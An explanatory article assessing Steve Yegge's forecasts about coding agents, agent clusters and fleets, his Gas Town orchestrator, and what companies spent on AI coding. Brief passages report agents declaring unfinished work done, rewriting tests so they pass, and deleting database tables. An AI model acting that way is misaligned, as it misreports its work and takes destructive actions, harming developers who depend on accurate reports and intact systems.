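# Steve Yegge's six waves of AI programming: the forecasts and how they have held up

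## The essay and its six waves of programming

Steve Yegge, a software engineer at Sourcegraph, published the essay "Revenge of the Junior Developer" on the company's blog in March 2025. He sorts programming into six successive "waves", from writing code by hand to the "agent fleet", in which one developer directs a hundred or more AI agents with the help of other AI agents. He gave each wave a date and forecast what companies would spend, how much more each developer would produce and which developers would keep their jobs.

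Yegge had worked in software for more than thirty years. He joined Amazon in 1998, later spent thirteen years at Google, and became head of engineering at Sourcegraph in October 2022, according to *The Full Circle of Developer Productivity with Steve Yegge*, Gergely's interview with him for the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter. Programmers knew him for his long, humorous and unusually candid essays, including an internal complaint that Google was far worse than Amazon at building platforms.

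Sourcegraph sold AI coding tools, including an assistant named Cody that Yegge worked on, and he is open about this in *Revenge of the junior developer*. He hints with a "wink nudge" at agents soon to appear in readers' favourite editors, and says near the end that Sourcegraph is focused on connecting agents to companies' code. He also credits his boss, Quinn Slack, with most of the ideas. Santo (2025), presenting the essay on the podcast *Changelog News*, told listeners to keep in mind that the most bullish people had an incentive to be bullish, but did not doubt that Yegge believed what he wrote.

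### A change of mind in three months

The essay appeared about a month after the AI company Anthropic released Claude Code on February 24, 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). Claude Code is a coding agent, a language model that runs in a loop with tools so that it can read files, edit code and run tests without a person relaying each step. On March 9, Willison (2025) quoted Yegge's reaction to Claude Code after a couple of days of use. Yegge called it "a wood chipper fueled by dollars" and said it made rival tools, including Sourcegraph's own, feel antiquated. This is some evidence that the essay wasn't pure salesmanship, since the product that had impressed him belonged to another company.

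At the end of 2024 he had held nearly the opposite view. In *The death of the stubborn developer*, also on Sourcegraph's blog, he urged programmers to adopt what he called chat-oriented programming, where they ask a language model for code in conversation and copy the results back and forth themselves. He expected this to last at least three years and perhaps ten. He wrote that people were "smoking some serious crack" when they claimed that agents could take over a project's entire graph of tasks, so that a chief executive with no technical training could launch an app without hiring developers.

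He argued in December that technologies that change how people program start small but usable, then grow through many public releases, as cloud computing and high-level languages did. Agents had no such record. Devin, the best-known agent, had launched to great excitement in March 2024, but he had heard nothing of it for eight months. As far as he could tell, nobody had released an agent usable enough to start improving. Claude Code was usable enough, so his reversal in March 2025 was at least consistent with his earlier test.

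In his reversal, Yegge gave up only the belief that chat had years left. The later essay still has a human developer in charge of every agent, and he never adopted the claim about companies with no developers. The *Predictions* page of his website, which an AI model compiled in June 2026 by grading his old essays, lists the December passage among his misses.

### What the human does in each wave

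Yegge's chart plots a separate curve for each wave from 2022 to 2027. He describes it as his best attempt to show how he personally thinks about the subject, so the curves reflect his judgement rather than survey data. The waves overlap, so an older way of programming persists while a newer one overtakes it, and a company may be in several waves at once.

In traditional programming, which the chart dates to 2022, the developer writes the code, runs it and works out why it fails, using an editor and error messages. Completions (2023) add a model that suggests the rest of a line or block as the developer types, and the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. Yegge classes both as manual, because a person still writes the program, and shows both declining.

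In chat coding (2024), the model writes the code. The developer describes the task, copies the model's code into the project, runs it, and pastes any errors back into the chat for another attempt. Most of the developer's effort now goes into copying text between the chat and the project.

Coding agents (first half of 2025) take over the work of moving text between the model and the developer's tools. Yegge's example is a developer who tells an agent to fix one ticket in JIRA, a bug tracker. To read the ticket, the agent may ask to download JIRA's command-line tool, or write a throwaway program to fetch the text. It then searches the code for the cause, proposes a fix, writes tests, runs them and revises the code until they pass. The developer has to approve each tool the agent uses, which Yegge named as one of the biggest delays. Otherwise the developer waits until the agent finishes, gets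 stuck or runs out of money. By his estimate, this removed the human as the bottleneck for 90 to 99% of the work. But the agents of March 2025 could manage only small to medium tasks. He warned that an agent told to fix all the open tickets would "get almost nowhere", so the developer still had to divide the work into smaller tasks.

"Agent cluster" (second half of 2025) is Yegge's placeholder name for many coding agents that run in parallel under one developer. He assumed a conservative average of five at a time. While one agent works on the bug ticket, another might be building a feature and the rest tidying the backlog, writing documentation and handling a deployment. The agent on the ticket works exactly as before, but the developer now has to notice which agents have finished, got stuck or gone off course, and nudge each one. Yegge was doing this with two agents when he wrote. He expected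 dozens of them to overwhelm a desktop computer and push development into the cloud.

In an agent fleet (2026), supervisor agents each run a group of coding agents and call in the human only when those agents are badly stuck. Yegge's second diagram, the "FY26 Org Chart", shows every ordinary developer as a manager of managers. One group might work through the bug backlog while another builds business features and a third carries out a long architectural migration. The developer would probably never see the ticket from the earlier example, because a supervisor would hand it to an agent and prod the agent if it stalled. The developer would keep the queues full and watch dashboards.

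Vibe coding appears on the chart as a dotted line. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the phrase in February 2025, and many people took it to mean accepting an AI's code without looking closely at it. Yegge first treats it as a whimsical name for chat coding, then widens it to cover any programming in which the AI writes the code, however carefully the human checks the result. Under that definition, a developer can vibe code by chat, with one agent or with a cluster. Vibe coding is therefore not a stage that a later wave can overtake, so its line keeps rising as agents replace chat.

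### Why he expected the sequence

Yegge argued that each wave removes the human task that slowed the one before it: first typing, then copying and pasting, then waiting on a single agent, then watching over many. He wrote that the last step, building fleets of agents, "isn't actually that hard" because programmers are "already very good at parallelizing work". He thought anyone who ran two agents side by side could see that another agent might do much of the nudging. He also noted that coding agents had arrived sooner than most people expected. He put the gain from each wave at about fivefold.

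This reasoning supports the order of the waves much better than their dates, because knowing which chore will be automated next does not show how long the automation will take. A few months earlier, Yegge had looked at the same industry and given chat coding up to ten years. In *From Vibe Code to Fleet Mode*, a talk he gave a year after the essay, Yegge (2026) attributed the dates to other people's forecasts, saying he had simply believed Karpathy and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, when they predicted exponential improvement. In an interview with Software Engineering Daily (2026), he also dated the insight earlier, recalling that by mid-2024, when models could edit files of up to a thousand lines, it was already clear to him that "you could farm this". That is hard to reconcile with what he published that December.

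Yegge says that developers must pay attention to what the AI has written when they build production software, the kind customers depend on. Supervisor agents spare the developer from having to notice when an agent is stuck, but Yegge does not explain how one person could give that much attention to the finished work of a hundred agents. If checking is the slowest step, adding agents lengthens the queue of work waiting to be checked.

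### The dated forecasts

The table below lists five dated predictions from the essay about how programmers will write code. Yegge's other dated predictions include a move of development into the cloud in the second half of 2025 and a roughly fivefold gain in each developer's productivity by the fourth quarter of that year. He wrote that perhaps the whole thing was overblown and readers would need to add six months to all his dates. He had argued the point with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which "capitulated" and called the forecasts plausible with that extension. A chatbot's agreement after an argument is weak evidence, but the six months are part of the forecast, so a fair test has to allow them.

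| Forecast | Date in the essay | With six months added |
|---|---|---|
| Chat coding is "for many" a last resort, for when they cannot afford agents | Third quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
| Agent clusters arrive | Third quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
| The job of software engineer involves little direct coding | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 |
| Agent fleets are "here" | Early 2026 at the latest | Second half of 2026 at the latest |
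| Programming by hand slides into obsolescence | Around 2027 | Late 2027 or early 2028 |

Yegge's forecasts make two kinds of claim. Clusters and fleets would arrive even if only a few hundred enthusiasts built them and got useful work out of them, while the forecast about the job of software engineer concerns an entire occupation. "For many" could mean almost any number. Yegge switches between the two kinds without saying so, sometimes within a paragraph, and readers can often judge him right or wrong depending on which people they count.

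### From waves to stages

On January 1, 2026, Yegge returned to the subject in a post that launched Gas Town, his own orchestrator, meaning software that starts and coordinates many agents. (By August he was saying that it had "effectively burned down", in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted.) The post replaced the waves with eight stages through which an individual developer passes. Today in Tabs' *All Gas Town, No Brakes Town* (2026) reproduces the list, which runs roughly as follows:

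1. Little or no AI: perhaps completions, and sometimes a question to a chat model.
2. An agent in a sidebar of the IDE (the editor in which programmers write code), which asks permission before it runs a tool.
3. The same arrangement with the permission requests switched off.
4. An agent that has grown to fill the IDE, so that the developer sees code only as "diffs", or lists of changes.
5. A single agent in a text terminal, without permission requests. The developer may or may not read the changes as they scroll by.
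6. Three to five agents in parallel.
7. Ten or more agents, which the developer still manages by hand.
8. The developer builds an orchestrator to manage the agents.

The two schemes cover much the same ground at different levels of detail. The essay gave completions and chat a wave each, but they are only occasional habits at stage one. The single coding agent, one wave in 2025, takes up four stages, which differ mostly in how much the developer trusts it. O'Reilly's *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code*, an account of a public conversation with Yegge, places the decisive break at stage five, where the developer closes the IDE and never opens it again. In Yegge's telling, a developer who is bored while one agent works then starts a second, and before long has six, one of which is always finished and waiting.

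At the Enterprise AI Summit (2026) on April 9, Yegge added a ninth stage, in which agents do continuing jobs in a business, such as monitoring a system or processing data, as well as writing software. An engineer sets up a team of perhaps two to five agents, gives each an identity, instructions and a restricted environment, and deploys the team. For an online game he has been developing for thirty years, Yegge imagined teams that introduce new players to the game and answer support tickets. Because such agents make mistakes on live systems, he insisted that every company using them needs a versioned database, which logs each change and lets people reverse it. He used "fleets" to mean large numbers of these teams, whereas in the essay a fleet wrote code.

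A list of stages like this is much harder to get wrong than a forecast. Potencier (2026), in *The 8 stages of AI engineering maturity*, notes that Yegge's levels concern the individual developer, and individuals can advance at any speed. Someone who reaches stage seven in 2030, or never leaves stage two, does not contradict the list, because it includes no dates or claims about how many people are at each stage. One working example is enough to show that stage eight exists, and Yegge was that example himself. With the waves, he committed himself to dates and, in places, to predictions about how a whole trade would behave. In the April talk he took both approaches within a few minutes. He conceded that not everyone would reach the new stage that year because "things are going really slow", then told the audience that everything had happened "exactly on the schedule that I predicted".

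## Did agents, clusters and fleets arrive on schedule?

Working tools for each of Yegge's agent waves appeared close to the dates he gave, and a few enthusiasts relied on them. By his own estimates, most developers were far behind. Fleets are the hardest wave to judge because Yegge's Gas Town, the best-known attempt at one, came out on January 1, 2026 and had failed by August.

### Coding agents and clusters in 2025

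Yegge dated coding agents to the first half of 2025, and Claude Code came out that February. Few people switched to it. In *Beyond the IDE*, a conference talk in Las Vegas later that year, Yegge (2025) estimated that 1 to 2% of the world's developers used coding agents. He had heard that even at OpenAI only a small minority had started using Codex, the company's own agent.

He said this was because the tools were hard to use. Agents reported that work was finished when it didn't compile, rewrote tests to make them pass, and deleted database tables. They also worked poorly on the huge, tangled codebases that most companies have, because a model could process perhaps a megabyte of text at once and the code ran to gigabytes. In his account, the benefits went mainly to people with new projects or tidy, well-separated code.

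In the same talk, he said he was running 12 agents at once. When he asked who else was, one person raised a hand. He named two orchestrators others had already released, Repo Agent and Conductor, and said he had started building his own three weeks earlier. *The Future of Coding Agents* (Yegge, 2026) dates the start of that work to August, so the talk took place around September 2025. Clusters therefore existed in the third quarter, as he had forecast, but hardly anyone was running one.

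Yegge's forecast was right for leading users. By January 2026, within the six months he had allowed, running several agents at once had spread a little. Kevin Ball, who interviewed him for Software Engineering Daily, was managing three to five agents while also leading an engineering team. Two friends of Yegge's who were building a startup ran about 20 each.

Merging the work proved a bigger obstacle than watching over the agents. Yegge found that he could follow about four agents on separate projects before the switching became too much, and 15 or 20 if they all worked on one. But agents on the same project can't see what the others are doing. If one rebuilds a program's event system while another builds its web portal, the second may have to redo its finished work because the code it relied on is gone. He told the Las Vegas audience that merging becomes the bottleneck once coding no longer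 is. In January he described a large company that had given up on the problem and assigned one engineer to each code repository.

Yegge also expected clusters to push development off the desktop and into the cloud almost overnight, in the second half of 2025. He was right that running many agents strains a computer. In January 2026 he had to kill 320 copies of Claude Code on his machine, each using about a gigabyte of memory. But he was still working on that machine, and he described a Gas Town installation as roughly the size of one computer.

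*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers hit the limits of a single shared machine at about 100 agents and then gave each agent its own virtual machine. A cluster of five or even a dozen agents is well below that number, so the argument for the cloud applies much more to fleets than to clusters.

The move to the cloud appears to have been gradual. Some companies started there. Cognition, the maker of Devin, bet from its founding on cloud agents that run for hours, but Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that the models weren't good enough in Cognition's first year. Much later, individuals could still do without the cloud. Corwin (2026), in *From one Claude Code session to a team of agents*, describes a side project whose agents work around the clock on a Mac mini and a few old computers at home.

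### Gas Town

Gas Town was Yegge's fourth orchestrator in five months. He built the first on Temporal, a system for running automated workflows, and told the Las Vegas audience to use only orchestrators built on it. He abandoned it when he found that agents needed tasks so small that Temporal became cumbersome. With the second, he tried to make agents better, but later decided that was the wrong problem.

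In November 2025, after leaving Sourcegraph, Yegge gave up on quality and aimed for quantity. A collection of Python scripts became the first Gas Town, which he redesigned and rewrote in the last two weeks of December. Around December 28 it began finishing improvements to itself without his help, and he released it on January 1.

The system divides the job among agents with fixed roles, which the project's documentation, pkg.go.dev's *Gas Town* (2026), sets out:

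- The Mayor is the agent the developer talks to. It breaks a request into small tasks and assigns them.
- Polecats are the workers. Each takes one task and works on its own copy of the code.
- A Witness watches the polecats on one project, and nudges or restarts any that get stuck.
- The Deacon patrols all the projects and deals with problems that a Witness can't solve.
- The Refinery merges finished work. It tests several changes together and, if the tests fail, splits the batch to find the faulty change and merges the rest.

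An agent that can't proceed reports the problem upwards, and the problem reaches the human only if the Deacon and the Mayor can't settle it. This structure is very close to the organisation chart in Yegge's essay, but much smaller. In the essay, one developer oversees a hundred or more agents, while according to the documentation for version 1.0 in April 2026, the system would "scale comfortably to 20-30".

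Gas Town was also unreliable, as Yegge admitted. Three days after the release he called it "just barely smart enough" and wrote that it needed a lot of steering. He told Software Engineering Daily that when he gave his agents hard design problems, about eight in ten got done and the other two got lost. He said half the roles existed only to remind the models to do their jobs. He had been so busy building Gas Town that he hadn't used it on Wyvern, his online game.

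Critics mostly agreed with this description of Gas Town but judged the system differently. Appleton, in *Gas Town’s Agent Patterns, Design Bottlenecks, and Vibecoding at Scale*, wrote that it cost thousands of dollars a month and was badly designed because Yegge had improvised it. She had used it only lightly, but friends who had used it more told her that it suited Yegge's brain and nobody else's. One user she quotes complained that the Witness regularly failed to look at things. She still thought that the division into roles, the constant supply of work and the dedicated merging agent were a rough sketch of what later systems would need. Klabnik, in *How to think about Gas Town*, was more sympathetic. He regarded it as an experiment and pointed out that its supervisors and mailboxes came from Erlang, a programming language with a strong reputation for this kind of design.

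*Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town*, by a developer who had been building something similar, raises a more serious objection. An ordinary program that breaks usually produces an error in a known place, but an agent that picks the wrong tool can return a plausible, false result, and Gas Town's first rule was that agents must always keep going. The supervisors did not solve this, because their job was to notice workers that had stopped. They also increased the cost, because they used more tokens as the number of workers grew.

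In January, Yegge forecast that better models would turn Gas Town into a "shiny, well-run agent factory" during 2026 even if he did nothing. He expected the models to play their roles naturally by midyear, and the average developer to be able to use and trust orchestrators by about summer.

Instead, Yegge released version 1.0 of Gas Town on April 3 and introduced a replacement, Gas City, on April 24. Gas City is a rewrite of Gas Town as a set of building blocks that companies can combine into agent teams of their own design. In his talk that month, Yegge said that large companies were using Gas Town for jobs where mistakes didn't matter much. He also said that once someone had 50 such teams, they would need a system to control and update them all, which nobody had built or could yet describe.

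By August he had given up on Gas Town. He had expected new models to rescue the system, but Yegge (2026), in *The Shape of Things to Come*, blames one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, for its failure because the model kept making small adjustments to Gas Town itself instead of doing real work. He also admits that he never quite got the system's workers to run all night, and compares it to a chariot that somebody has to drive. He had meant other people to reuse Gas Town, but he only ever used it to build itself.

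His next system, Wheelhouse, is private and made for Wyvern alone. He no longer believes in general-purpose orchestrators and expects every project to develop its own. He says Wheelhouse resembles Gas Town but runs many more agents, in much better order. He also says that with the newer model Claude Fable 5 he has cleared more than half of what he calls a 100-year backlog of work on the game. The models still can't produce artwork, maps or stories that his players will accept.

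As written, Yegge's forecast of "early 2026 at the latest" correctly described how a fleet would be designed but overestimated how useful it would be. Gas Town had the supervisors and the workers, but Yegge produced little with it beyond Gas Town itself. Wheelhouse is a better case because its product is a game with paying customers, and it falls within the six months he added, though the evidence for it is his own description.

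### Fleets run by other people

The best-documented fleet belongs to Anthropic, which used one to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, in 129 pages. The fleet had to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed them with occasional instructions about what to do next. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* dates the run to August 7–17, 2026, after the date in Yegge's essay but within his six-month extension.

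The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project recovered with Prove2Me, a platform Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. It keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so any agent can look up what is ready to work on. It also stores each proof in a separate file, so agents working in parallel don't edit the same one. Yegge had run into the same two problems, lost work and conflicting changes, on ordinary software.

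Anthropic later repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping. They worked with general-purpose tools and a shared database, without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. Martin reports that they finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first run, and produced a proof a seventh as long. They had a head start because they were given a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first proof. The 1,000 agents were ten times the minimum that Yegge's essay gave for a fleet.

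The Fermat project shows that a fleet could finish something very large by August 2026, but formal proof suits fleets unusually well. Lean accepts a proof or rejects it, so nobody has to read 13 million lines to learn whether they are correct. Most commercial software has no such check, and tests catch only the faults somebody thought to test for. It is still an open question how one person can review the work of a hundred agents.

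Willison describes an example closer to ordinary software, a service called Spawn for making games with AI. Its developer says that a swarm of agents now builds it autonomously, spending more than $3 million a month on tokens. The agents read error reports and users' complaints, change the live code and release new versions hourly.

Companies also began selling parts of the fleet to everyone else. Kilo's *Gas Town* is a hosted version of Yegge's system. The customer describes a job, and the service assigns it to workers, reviews the result and either merges it or asks for approval. Devin can watch a company's live systems and start work on a fault without being asked. Silas Alberti of Cognition expects 90% of agent sessions to start that way "in a year or two".

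In the middle of the Fermat run, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) described true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy". Agents worked together efficiently when one could treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but had trouble when they had to deal with each other as equals over a long period. This partly supports Yegge's preference for a strict hierarchy.

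### What most developers were using

Yegge has estimated the spread of coding agents several times:

| When | Yegge's estimate |
|---|---|
| Around September 2025 | 1–2% of the world's developers use coding agents |
| January 2026 | 10–20% use Claude Code, and most developers use chat |
| April 9, 2026 | 5–15% of a company's engineers are heavy users of agents, 20% use no AI, and the rest use Cursor, Copilot and chat |
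| Mid-April 2026 | 20% are heavy users of agents, 20% refuse AI, and 60% use Cursor or a similar chat tool |

These are impressions from talking to companies, and the two from April conflict. Yegge also sells talks and workshops to companies that want to catch up, so he has some interest in concluding that they are behind.

The last estimate started a public argument, which Willison recorded. Yegge had written that Google's engineers followed the same pattern as those at John Deere, the tractor manufacturer. Addy Osmani replied on Google's behalf that more than 40,000 of its software engineers used agentic coding every week, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the post "absolute nonsense". Yegge answered that Google employees had since contacted him anonymously to back his account. Both sides' numbers could be right, because Osmani's total includes engineers who run an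 agent only once a week, and Yegge wouldn't count them as heavy users.

Yegge's categories also understate adoption. He counts people who use Cursor, an AI code editor, among those stuck on older tools, but Appleton lists it alongside Claude Code as a product in which developers work mainly with the agent. A developer with an agent in an editor's sidebar is at stage two of Yegge's own eight stages. Some of his 60% were probably using coding agents, though not in the way he recommends.

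Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), a broader source with 30,903 responses, found that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. That figure covers AI of every kind, so it doesn't distinguish people using a chat window from people running ten agents. The answers about trust are more informative about how people work. The largest group, 48%, trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and under 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions. Developers who feel they must check the output would struggle to supervise a hundred agents at once.

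Yegge forecast that chat would be a last resort "for many" by the third quarter of 2025, or the first quarter of 2026 with the extension. In January 2026 he said that most people still used chat. The forecast was correct only if "many" means the heavy users.

His prediction that software engineers would do little direct coding by the end of 2025, or mid-2026, also fails on his own figures if it refers to the whole occupation. He had himself stopped opening an IDE months before the Las Vegas talk. But in April 2026 he described a company that had cancelled all 1,000 of its licences for IntelliJ, a popular IDE, and infuriated its engineers, some of whom kept theirs because they needed them. By his count, a fifth of engineers weren't using AI at all.

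The forecast that programming by hand would become obsolete around 2027 is not yet due. In April 2026 Yegge thought that getting all developers to use agents would take a painful 12 to 18 months, ending between April and October 2027. If he is right, the last of his dates may turn out to be more accurate than the earlier ones, but coding agents, his wave for early 2025, will have taken more than two years to reach all developers.

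### "Exactly on schedule"

Yegge has repeatedly declared the forecast a success. In Las Vegas he showed his chart of the waves and called it "spot on". He repeated the claim in the April 2026 talk in which he also complained of slow progress. In August he wrote that everything was "going exactly on schedule". His evidence was that he was running fleets of agents and that budgets were soaring.

In the same August essay, Yegge says he is "operating about 12 months in the future". If so, other developers would reach his way of working around August 2027, about a year after even the extended date for fleets. He treats his experience as an early view of everyone's because he sees nothing special about his work. But he also attributes his lead to an unusual amount of time, money and energy.

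The scorecard on Steve Yegge's website is more careful. Its AI grader, Claude Opus 4.8, rated the fleet forecast a "provisional hit" on the grounds that fleets of more than 100 agents are "real at the frontier now", though it named none. It left open how widely the gains have spread and whether the economics work, and deferred a full verdict to the end of 2026. According to the page, the grader chose entries for being quotable and datable, so the hits and misses don't amount to a success rate. The grade dates from June, about two months before Yegge announced that his own best-known fleet had fallen apart.

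## What companies were told to spend on agents, and what they spent

Yegge told companies to find about $50,000 per developer for AI in the first year. In 2026 the average Claude Code user cost $1,800 to $3,000 a year, although OpenAI's researchers and some individual enthusiasts used far more than he had suggested. He was right that companies hadn't budgeted for agents, but the best-known overrun involved much less spending than he described.

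### Yegge's budget

Yegge told companies to budget $80 to $100 per developer per day for coding agents. He based this on a single agent, which used $10 to $12 of tokens an hour at March 2025 prices, or $80 to $96 over an eight-hour day. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by them. At the time, companies were paying perhaps $30 a month for each developer's coding assistant. One company had told him it was considering $25 a day, which he said seemed almost reckless. By his arithmetic, even $30 a day would pay for only three hours of agent use.

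He calculated that running five agents at once would cost $50 an hour, or about $100,000 over a working year of 2,000 hours. He halved this to about $50,000 for the first year because developers would need time to work up to five. He forecast "thousands of dollars a day" for fleets, which fits his hourly rate, since 100 agents at $10 an hour would cost $8,000 over eight hours. None of these figures include the cost of the cloud computers on which the agents would run.

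| Agents per developer | Cost per day | Cost per year (250 days) |
|---|---|---|
| One | $80–100 | $20,000–25,000 |
| Five, first year with a gradual start | about $200 on average | about $50,000 |
| Five, full year | $400 | $100,000 |
| One hundred | $8,000 | $2 million |

Yegge wrote that $100 a day would let each developer double their output by supervising two agents, but at the rate he gave for running an agent, two would use up that money in four to five hours.

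The first of Yegge's two justifications for spending this much was a rule of thumb that an agent is worth roughly one additional junior developer over the fiscal year, if someone keeps it mostly busy for eight to ten hours a day. By that rule, five agents for $100,000 are a bargain. But the fifth agent is worth as much as the first only if the developer can keep all five busy with useful work.

Yegge's other claim was that spending would stay high even if tokens got cheaper. He cited the Jevons paradox, named after William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century English economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because people found new uses for cheap steam power. Yegge expected companies to use more tokens as prices fell, since their backlogs of bugs were "basically infinite". If the price drops to a tenth, a company must use at least ten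 times as many tokens to keep its bill as high.

### What the average developer cost

Anthropic publishes the average cost of Claude Code in its documentation. The table compares the figures in the mid-2025 version of *Manage costs effectively* with those Anthropic gave in August 2026.

| | Mid-2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average per developer | $6 a day | $13 per active day |
| 90% of users stay below | $12 a day | $30 per active day |
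| Average per month | $50–60 | $150–250 |
| The same over a year | $600–720 | $1,800–3,000 |

Yegge's $50,000 is 17 to 28 times the 2026 average. The $13 would pay for little more than an hour of the agent he described. Spending $30 every working day would come to $7,500 a year, and nine in ten users spent less than that.

Most of the gap comes from how few agents people ran. Yegge assumed an average of five per developer. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that a little over 10% of users of OpenAI's Codex ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Claude Code's agent teams are off by default, and Anthropic warns that they use about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session when each agent plans its work before changing any code. Seven times $13 is $91, roughly what Yegge told companies to budget for one agent.

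The comparison with Claude Code is limited because it covers one product, and many companies pay for several. Its average also combines occasional users with people who run the tool all day, so a few heavy users may pull it well above what most developers spend. Anthropic may also leave a figure in its documentation for months while use grows.

Rework reports that Gartner, a research and advisory firm, estimated that companies were spending about $10 billion a year on coding agents as of April 2026. At $50,000 each, that would cover only 200,000 of the tens of millions of developers.

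### The largest bills

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures for heavy use. *Research acceleration* (2026), released in September, reports that the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. A November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives a median of $2,400 for October. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. Over 250 days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, or 12 times Yegge's first-year budget.

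OpenAI valued the tokens at its list prices, which outside customers pay and which include whatever margin it makes, so it did not pay these sums itself. Its own cost is the cost of running the computers, plus any revenue it gives up by not using them to serve customers. An ordinary employer has to buy the tokens, perhaps at a discount. OpenAI also sells coding agents and is trying to automate its own research, so it has reasons to use agents heavily and to publicise that use.

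The September figures also suggest that Yegge's hourly rate was too low for this kind of work. If the top tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 a day and the next four-tenths at least $600, the average across all researchers was at least $940 a day. OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, or about 25 agent-hours. The average was therefore at least roughly $38 per agent-hour, more than three times Yegge's rate. OpenAI's researchers used far more money than Yegge forecast, even though they ran fewer agents than the five in his cluster.

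Outside OpenAI the evidence consists mostly of remarks to journalists. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, collects several of them:

- Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios in April 2026 that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". His team works on deep learning, so "compute" may include training models as well as running coding agents.
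- The New York Times reported in March that some people were running up token bills above $150,000 a month. That is about $7,000 per working day, close to the cost of Yegge's 100-agent fleet.
- Max Linder, a software engineer in Stockholm, told the same newspaper that he probably spent more than his salary on Claude.

The largest sum, and the hardest to check, is a $500 million bill for Claude. InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch article from June, reports that an unnamed company received the bill after its managers forgot to set limits. The cost per developer can't be calculated without the company's name or the number of people using the tool.

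Uber is the most useful case because it involves a whole engineering department. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information in April that the company had already used up its 2026 AI budget. *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) dates this to the first quarter. According to *大厂让程序员卷AI，4个月烧掉全年预算，CTO懵了* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), 95% of Uber's engineers used AI coding tools each month, at a monthly cost of $500 to $2,000 per engineer. Over a year that would be $6,000 to $24,000, so Uber used up its budget while spending at less than half the rate Yegge had recommended.

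### Caps, metered pricing and cheaper models

In the year before June 2026, many companies encouraged staff to use as much AI as possible, a practice that became known as "tokenmaxxing". By June, some had reversed course. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use and that Amazon had scrapped a leaderboard that ranked staff by it.

In *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？*, the Chinese commentator 江瀚视野 (2026) relays Bloomberg's report on Uber's cap. Each employee may spend up to $1,500 a month on each coding tool and can apply for more in special cases. That is about $71 per working day, slightly less than Yegge's price for one agent. An engineer would have to reach the limit on three tools every month to spend $50,000 in a year.

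At about the same time, vendors were moving from flat monthly fees per developer, which lose them money on their heaviest users, to charging for the tokens used. GitHub Copilot, one of the most widely used coding assistants, angered many developers when it switched to token billing. Token billing gives companies a reason to economise but makes their bills harder to predict. Many vendors also don't make clear how they count tokens, according to Davison (2026) in *AI coding costs set to outstrip developer salaries*.

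Uber also made each task cheaper. Mills reports that it sends small jobs to less expensive models and limits interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens, even when the model can handle a million. Engineers can see a session's running cost in their terminals. Uber used to store the text of a session for five minutes, but engineers often paused for longer and the model then had to process everything again at full price, so the company now stores it for an hour. It has also experimented with open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves. With the same AI model, the cost of 1,000 requests fell by nearly 34% from its peak in April.

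By August, Neppalli Naga was saying that tokenmaxxing was coming to an end, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Uber’s tech chief says the AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ era is ending*. In March, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had proposed that companies give engineers tokens worth about half their base salary. For someone on $100,000, that would be about $50,000, the same as Yegge's figure. Nvidia has an interest in the idea because it sells the chips the models run on.

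### Whether cheaper tokens raised spending

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. According to an index quoted by ITPro, the price of a million tokens fell from over $2 in June 2026 to 99 cents on September 5.

Spending rose anyway in the two cases where figures can be compared over time. The average daily cost of Claude Code roughly doubled between mid-2025 and August 2026. At OpenAI, a chart that Willison describes shows the median researcher's daily use rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. Emberson measured similar growth in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

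Yegge predicted this surge in spending, but the Jevons paradox may not be the main reason for it. The paradox describes people using more of something because it has become cheaper. InternetUA's summary dates the surge to the release of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were much better at programming. Developers may have used more tokens mainly because the agents had started to work, and might have done so even at the old prices.

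Uber is a partial exception. Its weekly agent requests grew 9.4 times after February, while its total AI spending stayed level from April. Level spending fits Yegge's forecast, which was only that higher use would offset lower prices. But Uber kept its spending level with caps and cheaper models, so a company can apparently control its bill without giving up agents.

### Gartner's forecast for 2028

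Gartner (2026) predicted in June that AI coding would cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028. It expects developers who now use agents lightly to become regular users, and their employers to pay for the extra use through metered pricing. Nitish Tyagi, a Gartner analyst, also expects model prices to rise as AI companies try to recover their investments and become profitable.

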